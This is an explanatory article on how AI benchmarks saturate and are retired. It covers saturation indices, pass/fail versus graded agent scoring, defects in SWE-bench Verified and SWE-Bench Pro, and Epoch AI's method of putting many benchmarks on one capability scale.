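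A curve's shape also depends on when the data end. To compare jumps across benchmarks, the researchers divided each jump by the total gain from the first record to the last. In the invented leaderboard with records of 80, 84 and 85, the two jumps become 0.8 and 0.2, which looks like early growth and then a plateau. If another team later scored 95, the total gain would be 15 points and the jumps would become 0.27, 0.07 and 0.67, which looks like a late burst. More than a fifth of the real curves had such a burst, so it is risky to call any plateau final.

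The same problem affects counts of abandoned benchmarks. Few benchmarks stopped getting results before 2020, and the number that stopped each year peaked in 2021, but the peak may partly reflect the data's cutoff in mid-2022. Tasks lasted longer than individual benchmarks. No established language task stopped producing new records altogether, even though many of the benchmarks for those tasks did.

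### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* ignores the history of the scores and asks whether a benchmark can still separate the best current models. Its index starts from the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. It divides the gap between them by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that luck in the choice of questions would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

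index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the effective number of questions. When the gap is small compared with its standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and one of 0.9 or more "very high".

By default, n is the square root of the actual number of questions. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the researchers did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. This choice matters a great deal if, for example, the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth best 0.88 on a benchmark of 10,000 questions.

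| Effective number of questions | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.442 | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| 100 (default) | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.82 | high |
| 10,000 (every question counted) | 0.0044 | 4.5 | almost 0 | very low |

A conventional statistical test would use the last row, where the gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the default setting classes the same benchmark as highly saturated. A discount of this kind may be justified, because prompt wording and other details of the set-up also affect scores, but the researchers did not base the square root on a measurement of that noise.

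Of the 60 text-based benchmarks the researchers examined, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Counting every question can only lower an index, so it would reduce the total of 29. The order of the benchmarks is more reliable, as rankings under different settings had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the default ranking. But when the researchers sorted the benchmarks into five categories, only 18.3% stayed in the same category when every question was counted, and only 48.3% did when the third-best score was used instead of the fifth. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for saying that nearly half are saturated.

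The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The researchers treat the highest score so far as the ceiling, so top scores that are close together always count as near the ceiling. If five models all scored 30% on a very hard test, its index would be close to 1. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated with plenty of room left to improve.

According to the abstract, saturation increases with age. The share of benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. This is better evidence, although 60 benchmarks are not many for such an analysis. The result for size partly follows from the formula, which gives a larger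 test a lower index even if the scores are identical.

The paper also concludes that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but it compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Makers may well be unwise to rely on secrecy alone, but this sample is too small to show whether it helps. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, so expert authorship seems a more promising lead.

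### Pass/fail scores that hide differences

Sometimes a benchmark's scoring rule fails to separate the best systems even though its tasks still could. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) studies benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Most of these benchmarks score each attempt only as a pass or a fail.

Pass/fail scoring can hide differences between models, as ALE-Bench shows. It consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three tiers, each made up of models with no statistically significant difference from the tier's leader. Dong and colleagues then gave each attempt a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier, even though nearly half of all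 attempts had beaten the median human.

Raising the bar is the obvious remedy, but it moves the problem to other models. With the pass mark at the contest winner's score, the top ten of the newer models split into two tiers, while 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues instead propose a graded score:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, such as how many times faster a program runs. J_base is a simple baseline and J_ref is a human or expert reference. The score can't fall below 0 or rise above 3. If the baseline is no speedup and the expert doubles the speed, programs that run two, four and eight times as fast score 1, 2 and 3. Under a pass/fail rule, all three would pass. This score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench.

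Graded scores did not always separate models better than pass/fail scores. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning contests from Kaggle, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers and graded scoring into three. On SWE-fficiency, which tests how well models speed up software, the official graded score put all seven models in one tier, while a pass/fail version separated them into four. Many tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, compare a measured quantity with a threshold.

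Errors in the tests can also be larger than the differences between systems. In September 2026 the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier. For the median system, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had passed. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbours that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed as many, so the order of neighbours is mostly noise.

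Models' working on a saturated benchmark may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with 16 models and questions that earlier models had mastered. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of full transcripts, all from correct answers, and used its judgements to predict how each model would do on harder questions. Their predictions had 5.3 times less error than a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. That baseline is easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. Even so, the method failed to beat it in four of ten periods in mathematics and science, and it underestimated the first models trained to reason at length. The method could help extend a benchmark's life, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace a harder test.

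### Retirement for saturation and for defects

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a clear case of saturation. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The revision means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but it could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

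SWE-bench Verified fell out of favour mainly because of its defects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had curated itself. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes over details that the task never specified. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description.

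OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original solutions word for word, which means the models had seen them in training. Dong and colleagues looked at seven developers and found that the last main model release to report a SWE-bench Verified score came in April 2026.

The faulty tasks that OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the ceiling would be 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would be close to saturation. The real ceiling is less certain, because the top ten systems of September 2026 together solved 91% of the tasks. Leaked solutions could explain some of this, since a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the test expects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

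OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a stopgap. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The company withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. According to The Decoder, the best scores on the public version had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI named no replacement this time. If the estimate is right, some of the broken tasks must be passable, because otherwise no model could have scored much above 70%.

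Why a benchmark was retired affects how far we can trust its old results. Saturation makes a test useless for comparing the newest models, but a model that once scored 5% on it was still worse at those tasks than one that scored 40%. Defects in a test also cast doubt on its earlier scores. Some of the rise on SWE-bench Verified came from better programming and some from leaked solutions, and we can't tell the proportions from the scores alone.

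The reason for retiring a benchmark isn't always so clear. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines nine benchmarks. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 others as legacy tests, including GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which developers were still advertising in 2025. Legacy tests aren't necessarily saturated. They include the original Humanity's Last Exam, although the index now uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond. Different versions of Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and CritPt appear among both the current and legacy tests.

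Some of the new tests are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. Repeating each task three times, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces the random variation between attempts but can't remove this error. The top models on a small benchmark can therefore be statistically tied long before their scores approach the maximum.

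### Joining short-lived benchmarks on one scale

Frequent replacement breaks up the record of progress. In the 57 main model releases that Dong and colleagues examined, only a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same developer's previous main model. Epoch AI tries to repair the record by putting many benchmarks on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to new results. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

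expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b(C_m − D_b)])

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
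| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better, but it is useful over a shorter range.

Models that have taken both an old and a new test link the two. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. By the equation, its capability is about 14 points above the difficulty of the old test and 14 below that of the new one, so the new test is about 28 points harder. If a second model scores 50% on the old test and a third scores 50% on the new one, the third is about 28 points more capable, although the two never took the same test. With real data the slopes are also unknown, so Epoch AI estimates slopes, difficulties and capabilities together from many overlapping results.

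The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models up to late 2025 improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Individual benchmarks levelled off during those years, so a plateau on one test is poor evidence that AI progress has slowed. But how steady the trend is depends partly on the S-shaped curve in the equation, which determines how many units a given rise in score represents.

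The largest simplification is to describe each model by a single number, which Ho and colleagues accept is not literally true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A highly specialised model may get a low rating even if it is excellent in its own field. The number is still informative, since it explained 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of how long people need for the software tasks a model can complete.

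Very new and very old benchmarks cause further problems. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores are little help in estimating its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest in their ranking less than a year before it was saturated. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so as old benchmarks saturate, the index still needs a steady supply of harder ones for new models to qualify.

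The equation also gives each benchmark one fixed difficulty and lets scores rise towards 100%. If solutions leak into training data, the benchmark becomes easier for later models, and the index can count part of that change as greater capability. Tests that reject correct answers have the opposite effect because they hold down the best models' scores.
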